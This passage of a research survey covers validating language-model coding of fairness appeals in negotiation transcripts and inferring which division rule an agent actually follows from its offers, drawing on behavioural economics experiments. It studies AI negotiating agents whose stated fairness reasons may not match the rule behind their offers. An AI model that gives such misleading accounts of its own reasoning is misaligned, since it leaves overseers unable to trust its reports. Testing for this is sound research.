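Running a model again and adding another model reduce different kinds of error. Baranski and colleagues describe a coder's reading of a message as the sum of four parts:

reading = evidence in the message + coder's general bias + coder's bias on this message + random error

The coder applies the label if the total is above zero. Repeated runs of one model average out only the random error, because both biases stay the same. Adding models also averages out the biases if they are independent. If every model tends to miss the same shorthand, adding more of them just makes the wrong label look more certain.

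Repeating runs and combining models improved agreement with the human coding only slightly. One model run once had an average kappa of 0.726. Running it five times raised this to 0.730, and running three models once each raised it to 0.747. The full procedure, with 15 runs, reached 0.750. The three models coded similarly even though they came from different companies. The average kappa was 0.821 between two different models and 0.959 between two runs of the same model, compared with 0.668 between two people.

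Agreement among models is a poor sign that a message is clear. The human coders disagreed with each other about 1,147 labels, and all three models gave the same answer for 845 of them, nearly three quarters.

Another worry arises when language models wrote the transcripts being coded. A coder may share habits of expression with a negotiator from the same model family, such as another version of Claude. If the negotiator writes "a balanced outcome" as polite filler, the coder might be more likely to take it as a real appeal to fairness, or might be better at recognising it as filler. The studies described here don't settle this. People wrote all the messages that Baranski and colleagues used. In Yao and colleagues' games, Gemini coded the fairness appeals, but the negotiators were Claude, GPT and Qwen models, so it never coded appeals by its own family. Claude Opus coded some of the other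 labels, including in games that Claude Sonnet played, but the published agreement figures don't separate those games from the rest.

A suitable test would have a Claude model and a Gemini model each code transcripts by negotiators from both families, while people code a sample from each family. Suppose the Claude coder wrongly adds an appeal to 10 per cent of Claude's messages and 4 per cent of Gemini's, while the Gemini coder does so for 5 per cent of both. The Claude coder's extra errors on Claude's messages can't be due to those messages being harder to code, since the Gemini coder's error rate was the same for both families. Without the human labels, the researcher would know that the two coders disagreed but not which one was wrong. Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to use at least one coder from a family that isn't negotiating.

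### How do labelling errors affect the results?

If mistakes in the labels have nothing to do with the outcome, they shrink the measured relationship by a predictable amount:

measured difference = true difference × (a − b)

Here a is the proportion of labelled messages that really make the appeal, and b is the proportion of unlabelled messages that do. For the coder described earlier, who classifies 97.5 per cent of messages correctly, a − b is 0.95 if half the messages appeal to need, so a true difference of 15 percentage points appears as about 14. If only 5 per cent do, a − b falls to about 0.67, and the same difference appears as 10. Studies of rare appeals are therefore more likely to miss real effects.

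Coding mistakes that depend on the outcome can create an apparent relationship where none exists. Suppose that 20 per cent of conversations contain an appeal to equality, whether or not they end in an equal split. The model mistakes some equal offers for arguments, and so wrongly adds the label to a tenth of the conversations that end in an equal split but contain no appeal. The label now appears in 28 per cent of conversations with equal splits and 20 per cent of the rest, so the appeals seem to predict the division, and coding more conversations won't correct this.

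In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such problems lead to wrong conclusions. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. The conclusion differed from the one based on human labels in about 31 per cent of cases for the best models and about half for small ones. The models' labels led to missed effects more often than to false ones. Error rates approached 70 per cent for results close to the threshold of statistical significance. The risk was no lower for tasks on which human coders agreed well.

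Baumann and colleagues treat the human labels as correct. If those labels are noisy, as Baranski and colleagues argue, some of the "wrong" conclusions may have been right. The tasks also included judgements about ideology and humour, which differ from coding a negotiation. But the risk of deliberate misuse doesn't depend on how the models perform on average. By choosing among the models and a few paraphrases of the prompt, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no true effect. This is compatible with Çelebi and Penczynski's finding that wording has little consistent effect on accuracy, because changing a few labels may make a borderline result statistically significant. Researchers should therefore settle on the prompt and the models before looking at the results.

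People can correct the errors by coding a random sample. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduces a method called design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form, each message that a person has checked gets a corrected value:

corrected value = model's label + (human label − model's label) / π

Here π is the probability that the message was chosen for checking, and a label counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Unchecked messages keep the model's label. Suppose people check a random tenth of the messages and find one that the model wrongly labelled as an appeal to need. Its corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9. This value is odd for a single message because it corrects for both that error and about nine similar ones that nobody checked. The analysis then uses the corrected values in place of the labels.

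Yao and colleagues' figures show how many checked rounds the correction needs. Gemini applied the fairness tag to 17.4 per cent of all 2,880 rounds. If the 40 checked rounds were a random sample, the correction would lower this estimate by 7.5 points, to about 10 per cent, with a confidence interval from about 0 to 21 per cent. With 400 checked rounds and the same error rates, the margin of error would be about 3.4 points either way.

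The method relies on accurate human labels, so it can't correct a mistake that the people checking the sample also make. The version in the 2023 paper is also designed for studies in which the label is the outcome, such as a study of whether people with a known minimum appeal to need more often. When the label is the predictor, as in a study of whether appeals to desert lead to proportional divisions, researchers need to use a different correction or analyse only the human-coded sample.

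Baumann and colleagues found that corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate but could raise the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model kept false positives at around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. But a small human sample will miss many weak effects. If a false discovery would do more harm than a missed one, the main result should come from the human sample.

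### A validation procedure for the four labels

The following procedure combines these lessons. The sample sizes are a reasonable starting point for a study with several thousand messages.

1. Write the codebook for people first, with the four appeals and the additional labels described earlier. Ask a separate yes-or-no question about each label for each speaker. Give the coders the facts that the negotiators knew, but not the final division.

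2. Set aside two random samples of whole conversations, one for improving the prompt and one for the final test. Messages from one conversation should never appear in both, because the parties may share shorthand. Two people should code both samples independently before seeing any of the model's labels, and then settle their differences.

3. Give the codebook to at least two large models from different companies. One run each is usually enough. Read every disagreement with the human labels in the first sample, add explanations of shorthand and difficult cases, and repeat until the remaining disagreements are mostly about messages that also divided the people.

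4. Fix the prompt, the models and the rule for combining their labels, then run them once on the test sample. For each of the four labels, publish the table of counts and compare the kappa between model and human with the kappa between the two people. About 400 messages will give a usable estimate for common appeals.

5. Check rare appeals separately. Suppose there are 5,000 messages and the model labels 250 of them "need". People could check 100 of those and 300 of the other 4,750. If they confirm 70 of the 100 and find 6 missed appeals among the 300, the estimated total is 250 × 0.70 + 4,750 × 0.02 = 270. That is close to the model's count, but the model has missed about 95 of the 270. The second figure is rough, since 6 is a small number, and the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 200.

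6. Compare the model's error rates across the groups in the study, such as conversations that ended equally and those that didn't, or transcripts by different families of models. If the rates differ, the model's labels can create a false difference between the groups, and the results need correcting or should come from the human labels.

7. Run the main analysis with the model's labels, with corrected labels where a suitable method exists, and with the human sample alone. Report all the results, including any from prompts or models that the researchers tried and dropped.

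Software can handle much of the routine work. NYU Abu Dhabi's *LLM Coding*, a web tool that Baranski, Cooper and Lee built around their method, groups messages into units, runs several models and flags answers that don't fit the codebook. Its documentation advises researchers to keep the source files, settings and individual answers, because companies may change or withdraw a model and the same prompt may give different labels later. The tool cannot check whether a category measures what the researcher intended. Researchers can also give the model background information, such as the participants' actions, so anyone coding fairness arguments has to leave out the final division.

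## How can the rule behind an agent's offers be identified?

Accurate labels show which rule an agent states, but researchers have to use its offers to infer which rule it follows. One offer is rarely enough. Offers can distinguish two rules only in games where those rules give different shares. Even then, an offer may reflect self-interest or a guess about what the other side will accept, as well as a belief about fairness.

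### Three games with 120 units

In the computing example (game 1), A contributed 80 of the 120 units and B contributed 40. Suppose A demands 80 units because of its contribution. In game 2, A contributed 30 units and B contributed 90, but nothing else has changed. A now demands 60 and argues for equal shares.

Each reason exactly fits the offer it was given for. But equality would give A only 60 units in game 1, and desert would give it only 30 in game 2, so neither rule fits both offers. The rule "claim the larger of the equal share and the contribution share" fits both. This is an example of self-serving selection, choosing in each case whichever fairness principle favours one's own side.

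A may have changed its mind after game 1 and now believe in equality. A third game, in which A contributes 90 units and B contributes 30, would test this. A would demand 60 if it now believed in equality, and 90 if it always claimed the larger share.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions of A and B | 80 and 40 | 30 and 90 | 90 and 30 |
| A's share under equality | 60 | 60 | 60 |
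| A's share under desert | 80 | 30 | 90 |
| A's share under need | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| A's share under efficiency | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Larger of the equality and desert shares | 80 | 60 | 90 |

A demand for 90 in game 3 would also fit desert, but game 2 already counts against desert. A and B swap contributions between games 2 and 3, which allows a more general check. Under any impartial rule based only on contributions, A's share in game 3 equals B's share in game 2, so A's shares in the two games must add up to 120. Demands of 60 and 90 add up to 150. No such rule can explain the extra 30 units, which probably come from self-interest.

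These games can't test the effect of features that stay the same in all of them. The minimums never change, so the need share for A is always 35 units, and "claim the largest of the equality, desert and need shares" fits as well as the simpler policy of choosing only between equality and desert. To separate the two policies, researchers could keep the contributions from game 2 but give A the minimum of 70 and B the minimum of 20, which would raise A's need share to 85 units. An agent choosing among all three principles would then demand 85, while one choosing between equality and desert would still demand 60.

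### Measuring the fit

The simplest formal method is to add up the squared distances between an agent's offers and the shares a rule gives it:

D = Σ (y − m)²

Here y is the agent's demand in each game and m is its share under the rule. For A's demands in games 1 and 2, D is 400 for equality, 900 for desert, 2,000 for efficiency and 2,650 for need, so equality is the closest rule. If A then demands 90 in game 3, D rises to 1,300 for equality but stays at 900 for desert. Desert is now the closest rule, although A follows neither. There is always a closest rule, even when none of the candidates is right, so researchers should report how well it fits and include self-interested policies among the candidates.

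A likelihood takes account of noise. Suppose an agent's demands vary around its rule's share with a normally distributed error, whose standard deviation is σ. The likelihood of the demands under each rule is then proportional to

exp(−D / 2σ²)

D is 0 for the policy of claiming the larger share. If σ is 10 units, A's three demands are about 90 times as likely under that policy as under desert. If σ is 20 units, they are only about three times as likely. Researchers can estimate σ by having the agent play the same game more than once.

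A policy devised after seeing a couple of offers may fit them by luck, because the four principles can be combined into 11 policies of the form "claim the largest of these shares". If researchers think of A's policy only after games 1 and 2, its perfect fit to those games is weak evidence, and game 3 is its first test.

### Separating fairness from self-interest

People often ask for more than they think is fair. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, model this as a trade-off between money and fairness. A person who keeps y out of a total of X, and considers m fair, has utility

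V = γy − β(y − m)² / 2X

where γ is the weight on money and β is the weight on fairness. Utility is highest where one more unit of money is worth exactly as much as the added unfairness costs:

y* = m + γX / β

The person therefore demands more than the fair share, by an amount that shrinks as they give fairness more weight. Someone who gives fairness little or no weight takes everything.

This makes a single demand ambiguous. In game 1, A's demand for 80 units could be the desert share with no mark-up, the equal share plus 20, or the need share plus 45. But the mark-up depends only on the total and the two weights, so it should be the same in every game with 120 units. A's demand should therefore change by the same amount as its fair share. Between games 1 and 2, A's demand fell by 20 units, while its fair share stayed the same under equality and fell by 50 units under desert.

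A compromise between equality and desert fits A's demands better. Someone who thinks the average of the equality and desert shares is fair would consider 70, 45 and 75 units fair in the three games. If they added about 13 units out of self-interest, they would demand 83, 58 and 88, each within 4 units of A's 80, 60 and 90. If A's offers are noisy, a sincere but somewhat selfish believer in compromise could easily be mistaken for an agent that picks whichever principle pays more. A game with equal contributions would help distinguish them, since the believer in compromise would demand about 73 units and the other agent 60.

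Cappelen and colleagues estimated their model from an experiment with 96 business students. Each student received 300 Norwegian kroner and could invest up to 200 in each of two games, with a different partner in each. A computer had randomly assigned each student a rate of return that doubled or quadrupled investments. Each partner then proposed a division of their joint income, and the computer chose one proposal to carry out. This is a dictator game, in which the other person cannot refuse.

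The model has three possible ideals of fairness. Strict egalitarians divide the total equally. Liberal egalitarians divide it in proportion to investment, because people choose how much to invest but not their rate of return. Libertarians think each person should keep what they produced. The last two ideals reward contribution but measure it differently. The table shows an example of each kind of situation, with the amount in kroner that each ideal gives the first player.

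| First and second player's investments | Total income | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian | Situations of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200, both doubled | 800 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 44 |
| 200 and 100, both doubled | 600 | 300 | 400 | 400 | 50 |
| 200 quadrupled and 200 doubled | 1,200 | 600 | 600 | 800 | 54 |
| 200 quadrupled and 100 doubled | 1,000 | 500 | 667 | 800 | 42 |

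Only the last example separates all three ideals, and two of them can still agree when the players' investments and rates of return both differ. If one player quadruples 100 kroner and the other doubles 200, each produces 400, so strict egalitarians and libertarians would both split the total equally.

Average offers are no help. Under any of the ideals, the two players' fair shares add up to the total, so the average fair offer is always half. Cappelen and colleagues instead looked at how each student's offers varied with the investments and rates of return. They added random error to the utility of each possible proposal, which gives the probability of choosing y as

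P(y) = exp(V(y)) / Σ exp(V(s))

where the sum covers every proposal s that was available. For each student, they multiplied the probabilities of the two proposals and averaged the result over the possible weights on fairness. They then averaged over the three ideals, weighting each by its share of the population:

L = Σₖ λₖ ∫ P(y₁ | k, β) P(y₂ | k, β) f(β) dβ

Here λₖ is the share of people who hold ideal k, f(β) describes how the weight on fairness varies between people, and y₁ and y₂ are the student's two proposals. The estimates are the values that make all the students' proposals most likely.

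By these estimates, 43.5 per cent of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1 per cent were liberal egalitarians and 18.4 per cent were libertarians. The standard errors are between 7 and 9 percentage points, so the order of the first two is uncertain. But all three ideals seem to be needed to explain the proposals, since leaving out even the libertarians, the smallest group, makes the observed proposals about half a million times less likely.

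The model describes the group much better than it describes any individual. Of the 96 students, 75 offered less than any of the three ideals required, and Cappelen and colleagues did not try to classify students individually. Comparing an agent's stated rule with the rule behind its offers requires classifying individuals, which takes more than two offers from each.

The estimates also show that a single demand can be misleading. The median weight on fairness implies a mark-up of about 13 per cent of the total, or 16 units in the computing example. A typical believer in equality would therefore demand about 76 units in game 1, which is closer to the desert share of 80 than to the equal share of 60.

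Cappelen and colleagues tested whether students chose whichever ideal favoured them most by comparing their demands when the three ideals conflicted and when all three recommended an equal split. Choosing the most favourable ideal each time would have raised the share a student could justify from 50 to 59.3 per cent on average. Students actually demanded 73 per cent when the ideals conflicted and 71 per cent when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, about 30 per cent of students demanded everything in both situations, so they could not have asked for more when the ideals conflicted. The result counts against widespread self-serving choice of ideals in this experiment, but some students may still have chosen that way.

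### Why are bargaining offers harder to read?

Unlike a dictator, a bargainer has to consider what the other person will accept. Suppose A cares only about its own share. In game 1, it expects B to accept 40 units but no less, so it demands 80. In game 2, it expects B to hold out for 60 because B contributed more, so it demands 60. These are the same demands as before, but A isn't following any fairness principle. Castillo, Cross and Freer, citing the economist Charles Manski, note more generally that decision rules can't be identified separately from beliefs in strategic settings.

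One solution is to measure A's beliefs about what B will accept, for example by paying A for accurate predictions. Another is to have A play the same games in the role of dictator, where B cannot reject the split. The selfish agent would take all 120 units, while an agent that cared about its chosen principle would still leave some for B.

The stage of the negotiation also matters, because an opening demand may leave room for concessions and a later one may be a response to the other side's offers. Luhan, Poulsen and Roos (*Money or morality*, 2019) studied students who earned money in a quiz, a counting task and a coin toss, then bargained in pairs over their joint earnings. They classified each offer by the closest of four ideals. Among offers that fitted only one ideal, 43 per cent of opening offers were libertarian, compared with 33 per cent of accepted offers. The share that rewarded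 effort but not talent or luck rose from 16 to 31 per cent. A researcher who coded opening offers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same people than one who coded accepted offers.

Final agreements are especially hard to interpret because they depend on both parties. Luhan and colleagues adapt the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for predicting agreements, to include fairness. Each party insists on at least a fraction μ of what it considers fair. If the parties have equal bargaining power, they split the rest equally, so A receives

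x = T/2 + μ(a − b)/2

where T is the total, a is what A considers a fair share for A, and b is what B considers a fair share for B. In the earlier clash between desert and need, a is 80 and b is 85. If μ is 0.7, A insists on 56 and B on 59.5. They split the remaining 4.5 units and end up with about 58 and 62. The agreement looks like an approximately equal split, although neither party believes in equality.

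### Asking for a private view before the bargaining

Private questions like those Gantner and colleagues asked can show how far offers depart from what bargainers consider fair. In *Performance Information, Production Uncertainty, and Subjective Entitlements in Bargaining*, Karagözoğlu and Riedl (2015) studied 174 pairs whose answers to a general-knowledge quiz helped determine their joint salary budget. Some pairs learned who had done better, and in some sessions chance also affected the budget. Before bargaining, each participant said what division would be fair "from the vantage point of a noninvolved neutral arbitrator". The table gives the average percentage for the better performer, excluding pairs with equal scores.

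| | Better performer's private view | Better performer's opening proposal | Worse performer's private view | Worse performer's opening proposal | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking unknown, chance affects budget | 53.3 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 40.8 | 50.2 |
| Ranking unknown, no chance | 54.8 | 59.8 | 54.2 | 48.2 | 51.1 |
| Ranking known, chance affects budget | 59.4 | 64.2 | 52.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 |
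| Ranking known, no chance | 61.9 | 69.2 | 53.3 | 47.9 | 55.0 |

In all four conditions, people on both sides opened with proposals that favoured themselves more than the average private view of people in their position. In the last row, the private views are about 9 points apart, but the opening proposals are 21 points apart. Treating opening proposals as sincere would greatly overstate how much the parties disagreed about fairness. The comparison is approximate because everyone gave a private view but only one person in each pair made the first proposal.

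When participants knew who had performed better, those who privately thought the better performer deserved more also made opening proposals that gave the better performer more. When participants did not know, their private views were not significantly related to their opening proposals. Private views were only weakly related to the final shares, even when participants knew the ranking.

A private answer isn't necessarily impartial. Participants who knew the ranking had already learned whether a reward for performance would help or hurt them, and better performers gave themselves more than worse performers thought they should have. Luhan and colleagues reduced this problem by asking first, before participants knew anything about the tasks. The questions concerned two imaginary people whose earnings came from effort, talent and luck. The researchers then identified which of the four ideals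 best matched each person's answers:

- Egalitarians split everything equally.
- Choice egalitarians let people keep what they earned through effort, and split the rest equally.
- Meritocrats let people keep what they earned through effort or talent, and split only the proceeds of luck.
- Libertarians let people keep everything they earned.

The study assigned each person an ideal based on their earlier answers. It then compared their opening offer with the share they would get under that ideal and with the largest share they would get under any of the four ideals. These two shares differed for 131 of the 182 opening offers. Of those 131, 18 per cent followed the person's own ideal and 51 per cent followed the most favourable one. Without the earlier answers, it would have been impossible to tell whether a libertarian offer from someone who had earned more was sincere or opportunistic.

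Even this method doesn't give a fixed standard. When participants answered similar questions after bargaining, only 34 of 72 received the same classification as before. Some may have changed their views, and others may have answered carelessly or held views that fitted none of the ideals well.

Asking participants to state their ideal first can also change their behaviour. Luhan and colleagues found no significant difference between their results and those from sessions without a prior questionnaire. But they cite a later dictator experiment by Cappelen's team in which the estimated share of strict egalitarians was 43.5 per cent normally and 20.2 per cent when participants had to state an ideal first. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that bargains without being asked.

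### Three tests of faithfulness

The weakest test is whether the stated reason fits the offer it accompanies. Agent A passes this test in games 1 and 2, but any agent that can choose a reason after choosing its demand will pass easily.

A stricter test is whether the stated rule predicts the agent's offers in new games. A's appeal to desert in game 1 predicts a demand of 30 in game 2, but A demanded 60, so the stated rule fails the test. The new games have to include some in which the stated rule would give the agent less than another rule would. If A had contributed more than half the units in every game, its policy of claiming the larger share would always have matched desert.

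A rule can predict an agent's offers well even if the agent is following a different rule. Suppose that, in a set of games, the player who contributes more can also get more units elsewhere if the talks fail. An agent that cares only about this outside option would demand more when it had contributed more, and might appear to believe in desert.

The strictest test is therefore to change only the feature that the agent cites and see whether the offer changes as the stated rule requires. In game 1, researchers could swap the contributions so that A supplied 40 units and B supplied 80. If A follows desert, its demand should fall from 80 to 40. If A claims whichever is larger, an equal share or a share proportional to its contribution, its demand will fall only to 60. Researchers need to check how far the demand falls, because it falls in both cases. Raising A's contribution from 80 to 90 wouldn't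 distinguish the two rules, since A would demand 90 under either.

An appeal to equality needs the opposite check because it cites no difference between the parties. A's demand should stay the same when their contributions or needs change. Only the contributions change from game 2 to game 3, so if A's demand rises from 60 to 90, its earlier appeal to equality fails this check.

Researchers should allow for mark-ups in all three tests. An agent that believes in desert but always asks for 10 extra units would demand 90 in game 1 and 50 after the swap. Neither demand equals its desert share, but the demand falls by 40 units, as the desert share does. Changing the contributions may also change what A expects B to accept, so repeating the test in a version where B can't refuse is useful. People remember earlier rounds and may try to look consistent, so giving different versions to randomly chosen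 groups is better. With a software agent, researchers can restart the same negotiation and change one fact.

### Comparing stated and inferred rules

Suppose 200 agents each give one reason in a first game, and researchers infer the rule each agent follows from its offers in several later games. The results below are invented and assume that all the labels and inferred rules are correct.

| Stated rule | Inferred: equality | Inferred: desert | Inferred: need | Inferred: efficiency | Inferred: self-serving selection | Total |
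|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 40 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 34 | 80 |
| Desert | 5 | 30 | 0 | 3 | 32 | 70 |
| Need | 6 | 1 | 18 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Efficiency | 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 53 | 38 | 20 | 13 | 76 | 200 |

The stated and inferred rules match for 98 agents, or 49 per cent, compared with about 19 per cent if the same labels were paired at random. Only 40 of the 80 agents that appealed to equality followed it, but they made up most of the 53 agents that did. Most of the mismatches involve self-serving selection. Without that category, researchers would have had to assign those 76 agents to the closest fixed principle, and some would have matched their stated rule by accident.

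Coding errors usually lower the match between stated and inferred rules. If the coder labels 90 per cent of the reasons correctly and spreads the mistakes evenly over the other three principles, the expected match falls from 49 to about 44 per cent. If every agent followed its stated rule, errors of this kind in 10 per cent of the stated rules and 20 per cent of the inferred rules would reduce the match from 100 to about 73 per cent. A reader might wrongly conclude that about a quarter of the agents were misrepresenting their rules. Researchers should therefore estimate both error rates and calculate the match they would expect if every agent followed its stated rule.

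Some errors raise the match instead, such as those made by a coder who has seen the offers. Including games in which the rules give the same share also raises it. In the experiment by Luhan and colleagues, 33 per cent of all opening offers were consistent with the person's own ideal, but this rose to 71 per cent when that ideal was also the most favourable one and fell to 18 per cent when it wasn't.

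## Do people's stated reasons match the rule behind their offers?

Luhan and colleagues found that people are much less likely to follow the rule they endorse when another rule would pay them more. In other experiments, people also chose rules that favored them, but the results don't show whether they knew they were doing it. Some negotiators argue from a principle they don't hold, while others come to believe whatever argument suits them. Many people also stick to an impartial rule when they could easily take more.

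### Fair pay seen from either side

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a demonstration by the psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis. Participants said how much someone should get for working 10 hours when another person had received $25 for 7 hours. On average, they thought they deserved $35.24 when they had worked the 10 hours themselves, but that $30.29 was fair when the other person had.

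Equal hourly pay would give the longer worker $35.71, and equal total pay would give $25. People therefore judged their own long hours almost exactly by desert, but judged someone else's about halfway between desert and equality. If everyone had used one of these two rules, about 96 per cent would have chosen equal hourly pay when they had worked longer, and about half would have chosen it when the other person had.

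Becker (2011), in *Accountability and the fairness bias in the context of joint production*, reports that Messick and Sentis's participants chose equal pay more often when they gained from it. This suggests that some switched rules, although the averages alone could also arise if each person adjusted the figure slightly in their own favour. Bargaining tactics are an unlikely explanation because the work was hypothetical and participants had no opponent to persuade.

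### Choosing the principle that pays

People face similar choices when they divide what they have earned. Suppose two people take a quiz and pool their points. One gives 20 correct answers at 2 points each and the other gives 10 at 6 points each, the rates Becker used in an experiment. They have 100 points to divide.

| Principle | 20 answers at 2 points | 10 answers at 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 |
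| In proportion to correct answers | 67 | 33 |
| Each keeps what they earned | 40 | 60 |
| Whichever pays most | 67 | 60 |

Each person can find a principle that justifies more than half, and their claims add up to 127 points. Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido (2011), in *Self-interest and fairness*, tested these three principles in a dictator game. No single principle could explain the dictators' choices. Which one fitted depended on whether the dictator was paid at a higher or lower rate than the recipient, and Rodriguez-Lara and Moreno-Garrido conclude that dictators chose whichever principle gave them the most money.

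Cappelen and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant sign of such switching, possibly because many of their students demanded more than even the most favourable ideal could justify.

The kind of advantage matters too. Becker's participants largely ignored randomly assigned bonuses and divided the money mostly by effort. When the random advantage was a higher rate per answer, they divided the money more selfishly. The higher rate was no more deserved than the bonus, but it raised the pay for their own work, which may have made the extra money feel earned.

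### Do people believe their own arguments?

A negotiator whose stated rule suits their interests may be using deliberate rhetoric, meaning an argument they don't believe. They may instead believe the argument because self-interest has biased their judgement. Or they may be honestly stating a stable rule that happens to favour them this time. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Deliberate rhetoric | Sincere but biased belief | Stable rule, stated honestly |
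|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a private judgement and reward accuracy | Less one-sided than the public argument | Favours the person's own side | Matches the public argument |
| Ask what is fair before people learn their roles | Little effect on private judgements or on bargaining | Less bias and fewer failed talks | Little effect |
| Ask the person to divide money between strangers | Divides it impartially | Favours the stranger in the same position | Applies the same rule |
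| Change the facts so that the stated rule costs the person money | Switches arguments | May come to believe another rule | Keeps the rule |

The faithfulness tests in the previous section rely on changing the facts. They can identify a stable rule but can't distinguish rhetoric from biased belief, because the person may switch in both cases.

Babcock, Loewenstein and their co-authors collected private judgements in a series of mock lawsuits. A motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence, say what settlement would be fair and predict how much a real judge awarded after reading the same material. They then have 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a deal costs each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they don't settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applies.

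Participants earned a reward for predicting the award accurately, so anyone who knew their case was weak had a reason to admit it. Plaintiffs' predictions were still almost twice as high as defendants' on average, which is hard to explain as rhetoric.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, varied when people learned their roles. Some knew from the start whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant, while others found out only after reading the evidence and giving their judgements. Konow (2000), in *Fair Shares*, reports that pairs who learned their roles late were significantly more likely to settle, settled sooner and had more similar views of a fair settlement. Everyone knew their role by the time they negotiated, so people who were merely exaggerating could have done so equally well in both groups.

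The original experiment probably overstated the size of the effect. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated it in a computer laboratory. People who knew their roles from the start again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect, although Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful. They also found that the effect was entirely explained by the greater weight people gave to legal arguments for their own side.

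In the 1997 experiment, Babcock and colleagues tried to remove the bias by having 23 of 49 pairs of business students list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Of these pairs, 4 per cent failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the others. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award was $4,676, compared with $21,783 in the other pairs. Someone who was bluffing would already have known the weaknesses, so listing them shouldn't have changed their prediction.

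However, the instructions also told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and told defendants the opposite. Some students may simply have followed this hint. But the team had found earlier that telling people about the bias did not affect their judgements or settlement. The people told about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune.

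Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that negotiators remembered more of the information that favoured their own position. Their views of fairness were more one-sided before they bargained than afterwards. A coder who treats opening arguments as a negotiator's settled view may therefore overestimate the disagreement, even if every argument is sincere.

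The lawsuits are about what sum of money would be fair, and people can disagree about that while accepting the same principle of compensation. The lawsuits are good evidence that self-interest affects sincere judgements, but not that it makes people switch between principles such as equality and desert.

### Treating a stranger like oneself

Konow's letter-folding experiment comes closer to testing whether people switch principles. In the sessions already described, disinterested third persons divided the money. In others, one member of each pair divided the pair's own earnings. Both members had prepared ten letters, but the divider had an arbitrarily higher rate of pay. Dividers took 59.2 per cent on average, while third persons gave the better-paid member 50.8 per cent.

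Konow then surprised these 36 dictators with a second task. For a fixed fee of $3, they divided the earnings of two strangers, one of whom had the same high rate as the dictator. A dictator who had knowingly taken too much could now divide the money fairly without losing any. But one who had come to believe that a higher rate justified a larger share should also favour the better-paid stranger.

Both patterns appeared. Among people who had taken more than half, the average share was 73.2 per cent for themselves and 59.1 per cent for the stranger in their position. Konow measures how much of each person's unfairness came from self-deception as

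(s − h) / (y − h)

where y is the share the person took, s is the share they gave the similar stranger, and h is the fair share, here one half. Someone who took 70 per cent and gave the stranger 60 would score 50 per cent. The average score was 57 per cent among the unfair dictators whose choices fitted Konow's theory. The group averages imply a lower figure, about 39 per cent, probably because those who took the most tended to treat the strangers more equally.

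Of the 36 dictators, 31 made choices that fitted the theory. The published percentages imply that 14 of them divided equally both times. Nine took extra and gave the similar stranger as much as they had taken, and five took extra but divided equally between the strangers. The other three favoured the similar stranger, but by less than they had favoured themselves. Equal division was therefore the most common pattern in this small group, followed by biased belief and then knowing selfishness.

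Konow also asked the dictators to explain their choices in writing. Of those who divided fairly, 63 per cent mentioned fairness, equality or something similar, compared with 18 per cent of those who did not divide fairly. One person who favoured the similar stranger wrote, "For some reason I believed that I was getting more money for a reason." Another, who treated the strangers equally, wrote, "I took advantage of the position I was put in." Most people who took too much didn't defend it as fair, perhaps because they had nobody to persuade.

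The second task is an imperfect measure of belief because the dictators had just explained their first decision to the experimenter and may have wanted to look consistent. Konow considered this possibility, but the data don't show whether it is true. About half of the unfair dictators gave the similar stranger the same share they had taken, and about half gave less.

### Why field evidence is harder to interpret

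In climate negotiations, the rules that countries defend can lead to very different emissions limits. Suppose two countries must limit their combined emissions to 800 units. One has 100 million people and emits 750 units, and the other has 300 million people and emits 250. Equal emissions per person would allow the first country 200 units and the second 600, while equal percentage cuts would allow them 600 and 200. Both rules are equal in some respect, and each country can defend the one that suits it, sincerely or cynically.

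*On the self-interested use of equity in international climate negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2010) surveyed people involved in climate policy around the world. The economic costs of different equity rules could explain which rules respondents thought each region supported. This is consistent with regions favouring rules that serve their interests, but the survey measured what respondents believed about the regions. Some respondents may have assumed that governments argue from self-interest and inferred their positions from that.

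Even an accurate record of what each region said wouldn't show why it said it. Respondents saw several possible motives for equity arguments, including a concern for fairness and a wish to make the negotiations easier.

A survey of school boards and teachers' unions in Pennsylvania has the same weakness. As Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* explains, Babcock and Loewenstein asked each side to list nearby towns comparable to its own, since negotiators use salaries in such towns to set teachers' pay. School board heads consistently chose towns where teachers earned little, and union heads chose towns that suited their side. Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), list "strategic statements" among the limits of this evidence. Respondents may have answered as if they were already bargaining, and they were not randomly assigned to a side.

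### Needs made to order

In CaSiNo, a corpus of campsite negotiations, the researchers randomly assigned each player's priorities and asked the player for reasons to fit them. A training video from Chawla and colleagues had advised players to start with high offers and to use their personal requirements to make convincing arguments. Each point a player won was worth 8.33 cents, so a player whose top priority was water wanted it for the points and only afterwards came up with a reason for needing it.

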